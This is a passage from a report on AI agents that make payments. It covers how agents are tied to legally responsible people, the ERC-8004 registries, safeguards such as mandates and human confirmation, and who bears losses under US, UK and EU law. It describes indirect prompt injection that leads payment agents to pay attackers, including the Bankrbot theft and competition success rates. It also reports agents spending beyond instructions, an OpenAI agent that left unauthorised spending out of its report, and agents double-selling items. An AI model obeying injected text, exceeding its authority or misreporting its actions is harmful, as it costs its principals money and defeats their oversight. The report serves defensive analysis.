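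A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn a proposal that would have required banks and money transmitters to verify customers, keep records and file reports for certain transactions with self-custodied wallets. FinCEN cited the administration's deregulatory agenda and its aim of making digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose". The proposal wouldn't have covered payments from one self-custodied wallet to another, but it would have produced more information about money moving between these wallets and banks or money transmitters.

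### What lawmakers asked in September

On 2 September 2026 the House Financial Services Committee questioned Heath Tarbert, Circle's president and a former financial regulator, who had submitted written testimony, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* (Tarbert, 2026). When Representative Bryan Steil asked what would happen if agents began paying in stablecoins, Tarbert called a framework such as the GENIUS Act "absolutely critical". He said that without US rules, agents might use offshore dollar stablecoins with weaker backing, or another currency might become the usual one for machine payments. Circle has a commercial interest in this argument because it would lose business in both cases, but the risks could still be real.

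Steil also asked whether the "settlement triggers and smart contracts" behind such payments needed more work. Tarbert answered "Absolutely" and said the industry was in the "early innings", according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*. A settlement trigger is the condition that releases a payment, such as the arrival of the forecast.

Representative Bill Foster was more interested in identity. He argued that the first thing one agent will ask another is "Who the heck are you?" and that an agent operating in finance needs a legally traceable person behind it. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records a related worry he had raised in June, that two agents might settle identity and authorization between themselves and the law might not be clear about what happens when the payment goes wrong.

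Foster's requirement goes further than the June proposal on issuers. Lena's company can be traced if it bought its stablecoins from an exchange, but the June proposal would not require the issuer or the weather service to confirm that before accepting a payment from the company's agent.

### ERC-8004 and identity on a blockchain

Blockchain developers' own answer to Foster's question is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents that launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe three registries in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* One gives each agent an identity, one collects reviews from its clients, and one is meant to hold independent checks of its work. The third wasn't yet running on any of the blockchains they studied.

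To register an agent, someone creates a token with a unique number. The token can point to a file that describes the agent, its services and where to reach it. Whoever registers the agent writes the file, and nobody has to verify it. The registry also records a payment address, which at first is the owner's. Changing it requires a signature from the new wallet, so an owner can't claim somebody else's address.

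By 13 May 2026 people had registered about 173,000 agents on three blockchains, but few of the entries led to a working service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid description file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

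The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can create another wallet and post the review from there. The median cost of manipulating an agent's reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. When Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left.

Gong argues that the legal principal behind an agent is still a human or an institution, but even an honest ERC-8004 entry doesn't name that principal. It identifies the agent by a blockchain, a registry and a number, and the owner by an address. The entry's file could link to a verifiable credential for Lena's company, but the credential would then provide the legal identification, and the registry would only provide a lasting label to attach it to.

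The label can also pass to a new owner, because the token is transferable. If Lena's company sold its agent's token to Marco, the agent would keep its number and reviews. The registry would clear the old payment address and show the new owner's address, but a supplier that looked up the agent wouldn't learn that the address was Marco's.

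## When the verified person is not the one in charge

If Lena's company sold its agent's registry token to Marco, the registry would at least show a new address. But control of an agent can also pass to someone else, or lapse, without any record changing.

Saying that a person stands behind an agent usually means that their name is on the account or credential, that they can direct or stop the agent, and that they gain from what it does. For Lena's errands, Lena and her company fill all three roles. Identity checks establish only the name. The bank then assumes that the named person also controls the agent and benefits from its actions, which is true of most customers but false in the cases below.

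| Case | Who directs the agent | Checks it can pass | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw principal | Whoever recruited the straw | All of them, including a live face check | Money that leaves as soon as it arrives, or the straw's own story |
| Stolen identity | The thief | Document and database checks, sometimes a face check | A complaint from the victim |
| Invented identity | Whoever invented it | Some database and document checks | A check with the agency that issued the number |
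| Hijacked agent | Whoever wrote the text it read | All identity checks, and the mandate if the payment is within its limits | A comparison with what the principal asked for |
| Agent that exceeds its instructions | Nobody | The same | The same comparison |
| Orphaned agent | Nobody | All of them, until a credential expires | A register of deaths or companies |

A straw principal or a false identity deceives the bank from the start. But a hijacked, disobedient or orphaned agent may belong to an honest customer, so stricter checks at account opening would not help.

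### Straw principals

A straw principal is a real, verified person who lends their name to an agent that someone else directs. The straw may do it for a fee, under threat, or without understanding what they agreed to. A nominee owner on a company form plays a similar role.

He and colleagues write that every system of real-name registration has produced a market in verified accounts, and they expect China's agent identity system to produce one too. That system checks a person's identity only once, however many agents they register, so one recruited person could register hundreds of agents for someone else.

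Criminals used people this way long before AI agents existed. But a human "money mule" who logs in and forwards the money sees what is happening and can refuse, keep the money or go to the police. A straw account holder whose agent does everything may never see a transaction after passing the face check. This differs only in degree, because recruiters already take over mules' logins.

The bank's one advantage is that the straw is its customer and can close the account. If an account looks suspicious, it takes little effort for the bank to call the customer and ask what the agent is for, and it might find that the customer has no idea. But a recruiter can coach the straw, and many honest customers would also give a vague answer.

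### Stolen and invented identities

A person whose identity is stolen doesn't direct the agent or gain from it, and may not learn of the account until a demand for payment arrives. An invented identity, which banks call synthetic, usually mixes real and made-up details, such as a real taxpayer number and a false name. Synthetic identities often take longer to discover because nobody sees their own name on the account and complains.

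Neither problem depends on AI agents. Hardly anyone had an AI agent with a payment card in 2021, yet FinCEN counted about 1.6 million identity-related reports from financial firms that year, 42% of the total. The reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity, which is not a measure of proven crime or of losses.

AI will probably make this problem worse. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, expects more convincing impersonation and synthetic identities, and warns that false identities could make firms less confident in the fraud data they share with one another. Agents also make it harder for banks to tell whether a human is using an account. A year of ordinary-looking activity used to be decent evidence of this, but it is weaker evidence when software can easily produce the same activity.

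Official statistics don't seem to count fraud committed with an agent as a separate category. The evidence on agents is uneven and comes from individual incidents and experiments. Mao and colleagues describe twelve ways a failure in one part of an agent payment system could cause harm in another, and mark some as more speculative because few studies or incidents support them directly.

### Agents that follow a stranger's text

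An AI model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. If an invoice, email or web page contains a sentence phrased as a command, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The stranger who wrote the sentence then directs the agent for a while, even though the account remains in the name of Lena's company and every signature is valid.

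People are already trying indirect prompt injection on live websites. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has found examples through its own monitoring. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another security firm, Forcepoint, found pages aimed at agents that can make payments. One page looked like a test of which agents were vulnerable. These findings don't show how often the attempts succeed.

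The security company Zscaler sent its own agent to live scam sites, running it on 26 models. With four of them, the agent made the fraudulent payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. It was a researcher's agent, and no customer had set limits on it.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an attacker got Grok, xAI's model, to pass a hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

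*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which participants wrote text for a place an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email. To succeed, the text had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

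Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That seems fair for a single attempt, but a real attacker can make many. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% each would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Attempts aren't independent, though, since most people repeat themselves and a few are very good at these attacks.

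The models date from late 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition through August 2026, in which participants try to cause harms such as unintended payments.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security firm Blue41, report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that an attacker could have used the digital bank's live assistant to deliver a convincing phishing message to a customer. This is the firm's account of its own work, and the test didn't involve the assistant moving money.

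### Do mandates and payment checks stop it?

A mandate limits what a hijacked agent can spend, but it doesn't make the agent choose well. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of Google's AP2, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and invented customer data, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

Every mandate in the trials remained cryptographically valid, even when an attack succeeded. In ten ordinary trials, the agent ranked sensible products first. In ten more, one seller's product description contained hidden instructions, and the agent ranked that seller's product first every time. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted what the shopper had asked for. In the last ten, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded twice.

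We can't tell from thirty trials on one older model how often this would happen in a real shop. The main test also measured rankings, not purchases. The shopper still had to approve the basket, so an attentive one could have noticed the wrong shoes. Under an open mandate, the agent would buy without anyone checking the basket first.

Checking each payment works better against outright theft. In *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), people competed for prizes by trying to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into paying someone it shouldn't. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attempts on 14 newer models, with and without ordinary code that checked every transfer against a fixed policy.

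Where the policy allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, they paid no forbidden recipients in 69,297 runs, and more than 25,000 runs still included a payment to an approved recipient. Uchibeke's company develops the check, but code that refuses any name not on a list should produce this result.

The low rate without the check, about 0.2%, offers limited reassurance because it depends heavily on who attacks. One contestant's session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. Most of the 140 came from attempts in which the attacker falsely told the agent that someone had already verified the recipient. That claim could not affect the code because the code never read the conversation.

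It also couldn't check whether a permitted payment made sense. Everything in the experiment came from people trying to misuse the agent, and Uchibeke didn't assess whether payments to approved recipients were legitimate. If someone tricked Lena's agent into paying Harbor Paper twice, a list of approved suppliers wouldn't stop the second payment.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) put up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents in a simulated market for restaurant meals or building work, and let some businesses use fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden instructions.

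Even the better models took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, so a fast seller could beat a better one without any deception. No payment check would catch this. The businesses and customers were synthetic and the agents couldn't learn from a bad purchase, so real markets may behave differently.

### When the agent does more than anyone asked

Sometimes no outsider has taken control of the agent. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000, to a stranger who had asked for about $320 worth of cryptocurrency. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* classes this as an error. The recipient gained, but nobody had directed the agent to send that much.

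*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes another case, in which an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. No customer was harmed, but anyone who supervises an agent by reading its summaries, as Lena does once a month, could miss such spending.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of behavior in a simulated second-hand market. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, gave 20 of its agents a model to test, and continued for another week. They tested five models in each market, each under three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 runs.

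With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals, the market recorded a completed sale although the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

The second figure is about dishonest principals, who are in charge of their agents. The 15.4% is more worrying for an honest principal, because nobody had asked for those double sales. Some of them may come from the design of the market, which let sellers accept several offers for one item and keep track themselves, as an informal classifieds site might. A shop that reserves stock automatically would prevent many of them. But to the buyer, each seller who sold an item twice would look like a verified person with a completed sale.

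### When the principal has died or dissolved

An orphaned agent keeps running after the person it acts for has died or the company has closed. There don't seem to be well-documented cases with payment agents yet, but subscriptions already charge dead people's cards, and an agent can do much more than renew a subscription.

If Lena died, her company would still exist. Her shares would pass to her estate, and the agent on the office laptop would still be acting for a real principal. But the bank's records would name a dead owner, and perhaps nobody else would know how to stop the agent, which might keep ordering stock for months.

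If Lena had used the agent for her own account, her executor would take over her affairs but might not know the agent exists. A human assistant loses actual authority on learning of the principal's death, but software may never receive that news, so the bank has to find out some other way. US law lets a bank keep paying a dead customer's checks until it knows about the death and has had a reasonable time to act. The rules for other payments differ.

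When a UK company is dissolved, it ceases to exist and its remaining property generally goes to the Crown. An agent that still had the company's card could then be spending the Crown's money with no principal behind it. In much of the US, a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds it up, so the agent would still have a principal, at least for a time.

Many banks already check their customers against death and company registers. Services that don't could put short expiry dates on mandates and credentials. If the principal had to renew an agent's authority every 90 days, for example, an orphaned agent would stop within three months, though some bills would go unpaid when living customers forgot to renew. Neither remedy works for a self-custodied wallet whose agent holds the key. No firm would learn of the principal's death, and if the agent also paid for its own hosting, it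 could keep running until the money was gone.

### What monitoring can notice

Continuous monitoring checks for changes in behavior, so it works best against hijacking. If a florist's agent has paid the same nine suppliers for a year and suddenly sends $8,000 to a new one, the bank can notice the change. Monitoring is less useful against a straw principal, because the same person has directed the agent from the start. An orphaned agent may be the hardest to spot, since it keeps doing what it did before.

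The main drawback of screening payments for hijacked agents is false alarms. Suppose one payment in 10,000 comes from a hijacked agent, and the bank's system flags 90% of those and 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it flags 90 bad ones and 9,999 good ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Staff have to check every alert or get used to ignoring them.

Mills expects this kind of strain, with warning signs arriving faster than people can review them and writing suspicious activity reports becoming a bottleneck. Banks can use AI to sort the alerts, but Mills warns that poorly tested automation could flood teams with useless alerts and miss new kinds of fraud. By 2030, some fraud may happen entirely between two agents, with no human on either side to notice anything odd.

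### Asking the human again

For larger payments, a bank can ask the principal for fresh confirmation. This should work well when an agent has misread an invoice, because Lena would see $48,000 on her screen and refuse. It also catches many hijacked agents, and an orphaned agent would get no answer. It does little to stop a straw, who can approve whatever the recruiter wants, and nothing to stop someone using a stolen identity if the request goes to the thief's phone.

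The confirmation also has to reach a human. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a live commercial wallet and found that the wallet's confirmation step often failed to keep the human in charge. They prove mathematically that reliable approval needs something outside the agent's control, such as a separate device, and that not every device is sufficient. The device must also be able to show the service that it generated its own key. Their prototype uses the secure hardware in an ordinary phone and asks for a button press or a fingerprint.

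This design is promising, but each bank or wallet firm would have to change its systems to accept such approvals. It also doesn't ensure that people read what they approve. At a threshold of $1,000, Lena might get three requests a week and look at each of them. At $20 she would get dozens, and would soon approve them without looking. But a high threshold lets through the wrong pair of shoes and any number of small thefts.

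### Tracing an action to an instruction

When a log ties each action to an instruction, software can check a payment against the recorded limits before it goes out, and an investigator can later see whether the principal asked for it. A recorded limit on the amount or the recipient could have flagged both the Bankrbot and the Lobstar Wilde payments, without anyone having to work out why the agent sent the money.

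*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) shows that a signed wallet instruction can be valid and still allow payments the principal never authorised. To prevent that, the instruction has to restrict the recipient, the total amount and the time of payment. A program can check all three in microseconds. It is harder to get wallets to ask for the mandate, and to get people like Lena to write down limits that match what they want.

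The log should also come from the wallet or the bank, because an agent's own report may be incomplete. The OpenAI agent left its spending out of its report, and thousands of attacks in the competition succeeded without any sign of them in the agent's final answer.

More detailed logs make tracing easier but reveal more about honest customers. He and colleagues describe options ranging from no record to a record for each session, request or message. Services that record every request can build a long history of what one agent did, which may reveal who its principal is. The same choice affects how quickly anyone can stop an agent. A service that checks the credential at every request will refuse a cancelled credential the next time the agent calls, but one that checks only at the start of a session may keep dealing with the agent until the session ends.

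With a good log, an investigator can trace an action to the agent, and then to the person in the records. He and colleagues point out that this is a specific person but may not be the one responsible. If the trail ends at a straw, the police have to find the recruiter through ordinary evidence such as messages and payments, and a straw who answered an online advertisement may not know the recruiter's real name.

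If someone hijacked the agent, tracing it leads only to the victim. Following the money usually works better. If it went to a bank account, the receiving bank has checked its customer's identity, although that customer may also be a front for someone else. If it went to a self-custodied wallet, the investigator has an address and must wait for the money to reach a firm that verifies its customers' identities.

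## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Suppose an investigator traces a $4,800 payment by Lena's agent to a hidden instruction in an invoice. That explains why the agent paid, but someone still has to bear the loss.

Contract law determines whether Lena's company owes a supplier for what the agent ordered. Payment law determines whether the company or its bank bears the loss once the money has left the account. Because contract law and payment law apply separately, a card issuer might refund a purchase that Lena disputes, and the supplier could still sue her company for the price. Regulators can also fine the company or the bank, for instance because the money went to someone under sanctions, but the fine goes to the government and doesn't repay whoever lost the $4,800.

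### Does the agent's order bind the company?

In the US, an AI agent's actions usually bind the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets software form contracts. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat an "electronic agent", the law's term for such software, as a tool whose acts count as its user's. Section 14 covers contracts in which both sides use such programs. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

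Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines whether the action is attributable.

Section 10 mostly covers mistakes made by humans. If Lena types 480 boxes instead of 48 into Harbor Paper's automated shop, and the shop gives her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel by telling Harbor Paper promptly and returning the paper unused. If her agent makes the same mistake, this right doesn't apply, because it covers only errors by an individual. Her company would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mainly helps when the other side had reason to know about the error. Harbor Paper might have had reason to know if the company had ordered 48 boxes every month for two years.

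It is harder to say who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked. The company could argue that an order caused by a stranger's hidden text was no more its act than a forged signature would be. An innocent supplier would answer that the company chose the tool and is responsible for what it did. Both arguments have some support in section 9, and there seems to be no leading case. If the supplier planted the text, the company can get out of the contract on the ground of fraud.

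In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, even when the result is unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This exception would help Lena with the 480 boxes, but it would help less when an agent picks an overpriced supplier, since the supplier may not know that anything is wrong.

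### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The model law depends on what each party knew. That test is awkward to apply when both parties used software, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

In April 2017 a fault cut the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine off from outside prices, and the exchange began closing some customers' positions automatically. B2C2 had set its trading program to quote 10 bitcoin for each ether when it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold ether at roughly 250 times that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

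Quoine argued that B2C2 couldn't keep the benefit of such an obvious mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades happened. He had set the price as a precaution and not to exploit anyone's error, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract. Lord Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

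The majority's test works for a program that does only what its author wrote, but it is much harder to apply to Lena's agent. The model's developer has never heard of Harbor Paper, and Lena typed one sentence. If the agent detects that a supplier has misplaced a decimal point and quickly accepts the offer, no human on her side knew about the error. The trial judge in *Quoine* expressly left open how the law should treat computers that could be said to have minds of their own. Lord Mance's test probably suits AI agents better, because a court can apply it without finding a programmer who thought about the deal.

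### Unauthorised transfers from a consumer's account

So far Lena has acted for her company. Suppose now that she lets an agent use her personal bank account.

Under the US rule, Regulation E, an electronic transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank must then bear most of the loss. A consumer whose card or password is stolen pays at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she is slower. She can lose more if she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

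A large exception covers transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access. These transfers aren't unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. In the official commentary's example, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker who was given access goes beyond what the consumer allowed. But a transfer by someone who obtained the card or password through fraud or robbery is still unauthorised.

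A bank would argue that it owes Lena nothing. If a firm runs her agent, she furnished her password to that firm. Because organisations count as persons, everything the firm's agent does falls within the exception until she notifies the bank. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, it is her instrument and she initiated the transfer herself.

Lena would reply that the exception doesn't cover her agent, because Regulation E defines a person as a human or an organisation and the agent is neither. She would add that if hidden text made the agent pay a thief, the thief initiated the transfer, had no authority to do so, and never got a password from her.

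Lena's argument helps her only if the agent was hijacked. If the agent made an error or spent too much, no "person other than the consumer" was involved, so the payment isn't unauthorised even if she is right about the exception. Her case against the bank is also weaker if a firm hosts the agent than if it runs on her own laptop, because the firm's role is similar to that of a cousin she gave her card to. If a scammer talked the cousin into making a payment, the cousin would be the person who initiated it, and Lena would bear the loss.

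She might be better off still if she never shared a password. A bank could let her connect the agent through the bank's permission screen, with a limit of $500. A payment of $4,800 would then exceed the authority the bank had recorded, and it isn't clear that a token only the agent can use counts as a "means of access" under the exception. This may be one reason banks hesitate to offer such connections.

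### Transfers from a company's account

Regulation E doesn't protect companies. Their wires and other bank credit transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. For a payment order in the company's name, it works roughly like this:

1. If the company authorised the order, or agency law binds the company to it, the company pays.
2. If not, the company still pays if the bank and the company had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith.
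3. The company can escape by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got in through its own systems or information.
4. Otherwise the bank refunds the money.

A hijacked agent usually holds working credentials, so its payment order will pass the bank's procedure. The exception in step 3 probably won't help the company, because the attacker got in through an invoice that the company's own software read. The company therefore bears the loss unless it can successfully challenge the bank's procedure.

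Two cases show how courts might assign the loss. In 2012 a federal appeals court found that a Maine bank's security procedure wasn't commercially reasonable, after thieves had taken about $589,000 from a construction company's account. The bank's own system had flagged the payments as unusual, but nobody had acted. In 2014 another appeals court sided with a bank over a fraudulent $440,000 wire because the customer had turned down the bank's offer to require two people to approve each payment. A company that switches off human approval so that its agent can work faster may be in the same position as that customer.

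Article 4A requires a bank to comply with any restriction on payments that it has agreed to in writing. If Lena's bank agrees to reject any order from the agent above $500 and then pays $4,800, the bank can't rely on its security procedure. A mandate that the bank has never seen or accepted doesn't have this effect.

### Cards and chargebacks

Cards are often safer than transfers. US federal law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cap also covers company cards, unless the company has ten or more employee cards and has agreed otherwise. But use counts as unauthorised only if the user had neither actual nor apparent authority, which is a narrower definition than the one in Regulation E.

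In 1991, a federal appeals court held an aircraft company liable for about $89,000 that a pilot had charged to its fuel card. The company had given the card to the pilot, who worked for another firm, and told him to use it only for certain flights, but he used it for others. The court reasoned that anyone who hands over a card for a limited purpose makes it look as if the user may buy things with it. A shop sees much the same thing when an AI agent overspends on a card it was given.

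Card networks also run their own dispute system, the chargeback. The cardholder's bank reverses the payment, and the seller can contest this with evidence. A buyer can dispute a purchase because nobody authorised it, the goods never came or the seller charged twice. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. None of the usual grounds covers an agent buying the wrong thing. A signed mandate would often help the seller here, since it is good evidence that the buyer allowed the purchase.

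### The UK and EU

Under UK and EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the payer may have to cover the first £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU. The payer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or failed through gross negligence to keep their credentials safe. The bank must prove the fraud or gross negligence, and a record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough.

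Nobody knows how this applies to an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Lena can argue that she never consented to a payment of that size. Her bank can argue that she consented to whatever the agent sent, or that giving software her password was grossly negligent.

Licensing agent providers as payment initiation providers would be simpler, because existing rules already set out who bears the loss. A firm generally needs this licence to start payments from customers' accounts at other banks. If a payment through such a firm turns out to be unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds the customer at once and recovers the money from the firm if the firm was responsible.

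The UK also protects people who make a payment themselves because someone deceived them. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of these scams up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100 from the reimbursement. The rule covers consumers, charities and companies with fewer than ten staff that also meet a financial limit. It does not cover card payments or payments abroad. Banks can refuse to reimburse victims who were grossly negligent, unless those victims are vulnerable. UK Finance, which represents about 300 financial firms, told regulators in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that it was unclear whether using an agent affects the threshold for gross negligence.

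The scam rule may leave a bigger gap, because it requires that someone deceived the customer. If hidden text misleads the agent while Lena is asleep, nobody has deceived her. A bank might argue that the payment was authorised, because she had consented to what the agent did, but was not a scam payment, because no human believed a lie. She would then be worse off than if she had fallen for the invoice herself.

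The EU has no general rule requiring reimbursement of scam victims. In November 2025, negotiators for its Parliament and member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. It would require banks to refund consumers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. It would also make online platforms liable to banks if the platforms leave up fraudulent content after being told about it. The new rules apply only after a transition period, so the 2015 directive still governs payments.

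### One $4,800 loss, four causes

The agent might pay the same invoice twice, order $4,800 of paper when Lena allowed $500, or be tricked by hidden text into paying a thief. Or a fake invoice might fool Lena into telling the agent to pay it. In the first table, she uses her own money, and the UK figures are the same amounts in pounds.

| Cause | US bank transfer | US credit card | UK bank transfer |
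|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Lena | The seller, through a dispute over the duplicate payment | Lena, most likely |
| Exceeded mandate | Lena, most likely | Lena, most likely | Unsettled: the bank if she didn't consent, otherwise Lena |
| Hijacked agent | Unsettled: the bank if the thief "initiated" the payment, otherwise Lena | The card issuer or the seller, most likely, except for up to $50 | Unsettled: the bank if the payment was unauthorised, possibly Lena if not |
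| Deceived principal | Lena | The seller, if nothing arrives | The two banks, except for up to £100 |

If the scam rule applied with the full deduction, Lena would get back £4,700, and each bank would pay £2,350. The results for an EU bank transfer would be much the same as for a UK one in the first three rows, but in the last row she would usually bear the loss.

Companies do worse, mainly with bank transfers.

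| Cause | US bank transfer | US company credit card | UK bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The company | The seller, if the network allows the dispute | The company, most likely |
| Exceeded mandate | The company, unless the bank had agreed to the limit | The company, most likely | Small firms: unsettled, as for Lena. Others: depends on the contract |
| Hijacked agent | The company, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | The card issuer or the seller, most likely | Small firms: unsettled, as for Lena. Others: depends on the contract |
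| Deceived principal | The company | The seller, if the network allows the dispute | Small firms: the two banks. Others: the company |

Larger UK companies can sign away much of the statutory protection, and their banks often ask them to.

Whoever bears the loss can still try to recover the money from the person who received it. An honest supplier that was paid twice will normally have to return the second payment, but a thief will already have moved the money elsewhere.

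### Banks' new terms

Since October, large US banks have tried to settle by contract who bears the loss in cases where this was unsettled. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from 24 November, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The clause itself seems firmer than this summary, since Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes it as deeming an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". According to Faisal, the bank also disclaims any duty to monitor agents, even when someone manipulates what the agents read, and customers must keep evidence that they revoked an agent's access.

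*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi's November terms likewise treat an agent's acts as the customer's, even if someone hacked the agent, and that PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), so the new terms presumably matter for customers who let an agent in anyway. *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the terms as a caution.

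The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for all of a human delegate's actions, "including those you did not want or intend". But a human delegate has their own username, and the bank offers tools that limit what the delegate can do. An agent with Lena's password has neither its own username nor those limits, so she takes on the same responsibility with much less control.

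The terms may also protect banks less than they appear to. Federal law voids any agreement in which a consumer waives rights under Regulation E, and under the official commentary a consumer's carelessness can't increase their liability. If a hijacked payment is unauthorised under the regulation, a clause that "deems" it authorised can't change that. Banks would answer that a customer who accepts the clause gives the agent authority to do anything, so the payment was authorised and the customer waived no rights. A court might well reject this argument, since the same wording would let a bank escape the regulation whenever it liked. Wells Fargo's clause applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation", according to Faisal.

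Companies also can't waive the core of Article 4A by contract, but it protects them so little against a hijacked agent that the new clauses make almost no difference to them.

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect litigation, but that litigation may produce few clear rulings. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, and hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $4,800. Regulators aren't parties to these contracts, so they can go to court.

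### Recovering from the agent's provider

If the bank won't pay, Lena might try to recover the money from the firm that runs the agent or the developer that trained the model. Her contract with either one will usually limit how much she can claim. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past twelve months. Under those terms, a $20 monthly plan would let her recover at most $240 of her $4,800 loss.

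US courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss, with no injury or property damage. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not money sent to the wrong account.

A little-used part of Regulation E may be more promising. A firm that doesn't hold a consumer's account can have a bank's duties if it provides an electronic transfer service, issues the consumer a card or other means of access to the account, and has no agreement with the bank about the service. The rule wasn't written with AI in mind, but it could apply if Lena logs in to an assistant and has it pay people from her bank account, and the assistant's provider has no agreement with the bank. Her login is arguably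 a means of access that the provider issued. If so, the provider would have to investigate her complaint and refund unauthorised transfers. The argument is untested, and a provider could avoid these duties by signing an agreement with the bank.

### Sanctions and failed checks

Sanctions are the one area of law where the reason an agent paid hardly affects liability. In the US, a company can face a civil penalty for paying a blocked person even if nobody at the company knew or had reason to know that the recipient was blocked. The maximum penalty is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the payment, whichever is greater.

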